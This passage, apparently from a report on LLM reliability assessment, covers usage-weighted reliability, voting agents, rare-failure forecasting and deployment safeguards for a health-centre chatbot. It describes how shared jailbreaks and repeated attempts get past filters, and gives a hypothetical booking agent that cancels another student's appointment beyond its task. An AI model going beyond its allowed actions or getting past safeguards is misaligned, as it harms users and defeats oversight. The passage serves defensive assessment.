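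Even a limit on all off-topic answers would not limit the harm from on-topic ones. The medical system's test questions were all on topic, and its general model got more than a quarter of them wrong without any certificate. A guide model might assign about the same probability to "take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets". Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it with what people want.

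The guide also evaluates each answer without using the question. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer about filing a tax return, so a tax chatbot might also give that answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

The health centre could use a certificate as evidence that its chatbot seldom gives legal advice, and so test its legal answers less. It would still have to test the medical answers in full.

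### Reliability weighted by use

To estimate how often a chatbot fails inside its domain, the developer needs to know what people ask it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the operational profile to this problem. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. For a single task, this probability is the average success rate weighted by how common each type of task is, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs.

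The method groups related types of task, so results on one kind of programming affect the estimate for another kind but not for law. Assessors give their initial opinions as ranges, and the method returns a range of reliability figures instead of a single one.

The profile's effect is clearest in two of the team's reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. The last two columns show the raw scores weighted by two different mixes of questions.

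| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 10% RACE-H | 90% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 84.6% |

If users switched from the first mix to the second, GPT-4o's failure rate would rise from 13% to 41%, while Sonnet's would rise only from 11% to 15%. A wrong profile therefore matters much more for a model with uneven abilities. The figures are less certain than this conclusion because the paper's table gives GPT-4o the lowest RACE-H score of the four models tested, but its description of the fitted results ranks GPT-4o second.

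The profile was also artificial because the team had no usage records and instead weighted each type of task by the size of its test set. Reading questions made up 85% of the profile only because their test sets were larger. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say nobody should use such a profile for a real deployment.

Reliability falls quickly over a series of tasks. A model that succeeds on 85% of tasks has about a 20% chance of completing ten in a row (0.85¹⁰). This calculation assumes that each task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. In a long conversation, one misunderstanding can spoil every later answer, and HIP-LLM does not cover that case.

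HIP-LLM also counts all failures equally. A misspelled medicine and a tenfold overdose would each be one failure, so the health centre would have to account for severity before using the result in a risk calculation. It would also have to decide what counts as a failure, because a language model has no specification that defines a correct answer to every question.

### Three models and a vote

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) extend HIP-LLM to systems that combine several agents. An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as searching a database or replying to the user. In their system, an agent reads a chemical's page from the European Chemicals Agency and extracts the official hazard statements. They gave the same page to three models and kept each statement that at least two of them extracted.

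They submitted nine substances ten times to each model. Technical errors spoiled three of the 270 calls, which left 267. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several statements, the results were:

| Model | Failures | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 70 |

The team had no usage log, so it assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with one statement and 80% those with several. Combining the three models' results, it estimated that the voting system fails on between 3.6% and 6.2% of requests. When the team let the share of single-statement requests range from 5% to 35%, the interval widened to about 2.9% to 6.7%. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that more tests of the agents would reduce the uncertainty more than better information about use. With a log, they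 could have used the imprecise Dirichlet model to calculate the range for that share instead of assuming it.

The profile matters little here because the estimated failure rates for the two kinds of substance differ by only a few percentage points. The Qwen model alone does far worse on substances with several statements. The same calculation widens that model's interval from 0.038 to 0.146, so a developer who deployed it alone would need to know much more about how it would be used.

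The intervals are also too narrow because ten runs on the same substance are not ten independent tests. When the team counted each substance once, the voting system's interval widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%. Clustering by substance was a much larger source of uncertainty than the profile.

Voting did not clearly improve on the best model. GPT-5-mini alone had an estimated failure rate of 0.05% to 3.6%, lower than the voting system's. The software that counts the votes can also fail, and if it failed on 5% of requests, voting would have almost no advantage over the middle model. The vote gave a wrong result in one of 90 runs, when a server error had removed one model's answer and one of the remaining two models omitted a statement. A developer who relaxes the requirement on each model because of the vote therefore has to test the voting software thoroughly, including what it does when a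 model's answer is missing.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send billions. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would allow up to three million failures in a billion queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces a particular harmful answer. Because language models choose words partly at random, this probability can be above zero even if the answer never appears in the test. The team then uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small sample to those in a larger one.

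If Q(n) is the probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, the method assumes that, for large *n*:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

The team fits *C* and β to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in *n*. One query in 10,000 would then have about a 1 in 460 chance, and one in 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

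Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models and automatically generated queries. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were.

The average error was a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries did so in 72%. The method is clearly better than the bell curve, but still too imprecise to justify a permitted failure rate without a large safety margin.

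Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The team also used samples of 1,000 queries to forecast this combined risk, and its forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the samples, and both came from the same source of queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their questions or attackers adapt to the model. The health centre could use the method to forecast the effect of ten times as many ordinary student questions, as long as students keep asking the same kinds of question.

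### Users who look for failures

A jailbreak can become more common because it works, whereas a shuttle's poor driving in fog has no effect on how often fog occurs. Suppose the health centre's log contains 300,000 questions and no jailbreaks. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the frequency of jailbreaks. If someone then posts a working jailbreak on a student forum and 1% of the next week's questions contain it, the true frequency that week is 1,000 times the limit. Emde and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks work when added to many different prompts, so users can easily share them.

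One determined user can do the same alone. A query that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000, and a program can send that many in an afternoon. The developer therefore can't relax a requirement about deliberate misuse just because the log shows little of it, since the log is evidence only about past users and what they tried.

Khlaaf separates safety, which prevents a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which protects a system from hostile people and conditions around it. The shuttle's risk calculation dealt almost entirely with safety. A public chatbot needs both, because an attacker can use it to harm someone else. Khlaaf would treat such attacks as one kind of hazard in a wider safety assessment.

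### Conditions without agreed attributes

Road engineers use agreed lists of attributes, but developers of language models have no such list for text. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let each assessor decide how to divide tasks into types, so two assessors could calculate different profiles from the same log.

A division that works in a test may also be useless in operation. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted substances by their number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. An operator could not sort incoming requests this way, so the team suggests sorting by something visible in the request, such as molecular size.

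Some of the most important conditions never appear in the text. A parent checking a child's dose and someone planning self-harm could both ask "How much paracetamol is dangerous?", so no rule based on wording could put one person's question inside the domain and the other's outside it.

### Agents that can act

Unlike a chatbot, which can only produce text, an agent with tools can change things. Suppose the health centre lets its system book appointments. If a student asks for an early slot on a full day, the system might cancel another student's appointment to make room. A check on topics would not detect that the agent had gone far beyond its task, because everything it wrote would be about health appointments.

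An agent's domain has to include what it may do and when. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for agents that covers the physical surroundings, the available sensors, the context, the rules in force and social norms. In its example, a robot may be physically able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy forbids it at that hour. If the robot crosses anyway, all guarantees that depend on the domain no longer hold, no matter how well it drives.

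The paper would certify the five parts separately, even though it accepts that they may interact. This could miss dangerous combinations of conditions.

### Restricted tools, filters and logs

The most reliable way to keep an agent within its task is to remove the tools it doesn't need. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, which have a fixed scope and only the tools relevant to it. If the booking system itself blocks the agent from cancelling other students' appointments, no prompt can make the agent cancel them. As with the shuttle's built-in speed limit, the developer can defend this restriction without usage statistics.

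The remaining tools still need limits, because a hostile student could ask the agent to book every free slot. The booking system could prevent this by allowing each student only two appointments at a time. Restricting which tools the agent can use also fails if one of them is too general. An agent that can run any code it writes may be able to do almost anything the computer allows, whatever its assigned task.

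A filter that blocks suspicious requests works like the shuttle's fog check, but attackers can keep trying to get past it. Suppose the filter catches 99% of jailbreaks in a test. If it misses different jailbreaks independently, someone who tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The filter may also be a language model that is fooled by the same wording as the main model, just as a fog check that shares the shuttle's camera can fail when the camera does. According to Emde and colleagues, attackers have bypassed many existing safeguards soon after release. Limiting the number of requests per account would help, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts.

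The developer can use logs to learn what ordinary use looks like and notice when it changes. If questions about doses rise from 0.5% to 2% of all questions, the health centre can test those answers more or send the questions to a nurse. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring the most dangerous queries during operation and forecasting how much longer the system can run at low risk. The centre can also switch off the chatbot for everyone at once, but that would not help a student who had already followed bad advice. The centre therefore still has to test answers about doses before launch, even if students seldom ask about them.
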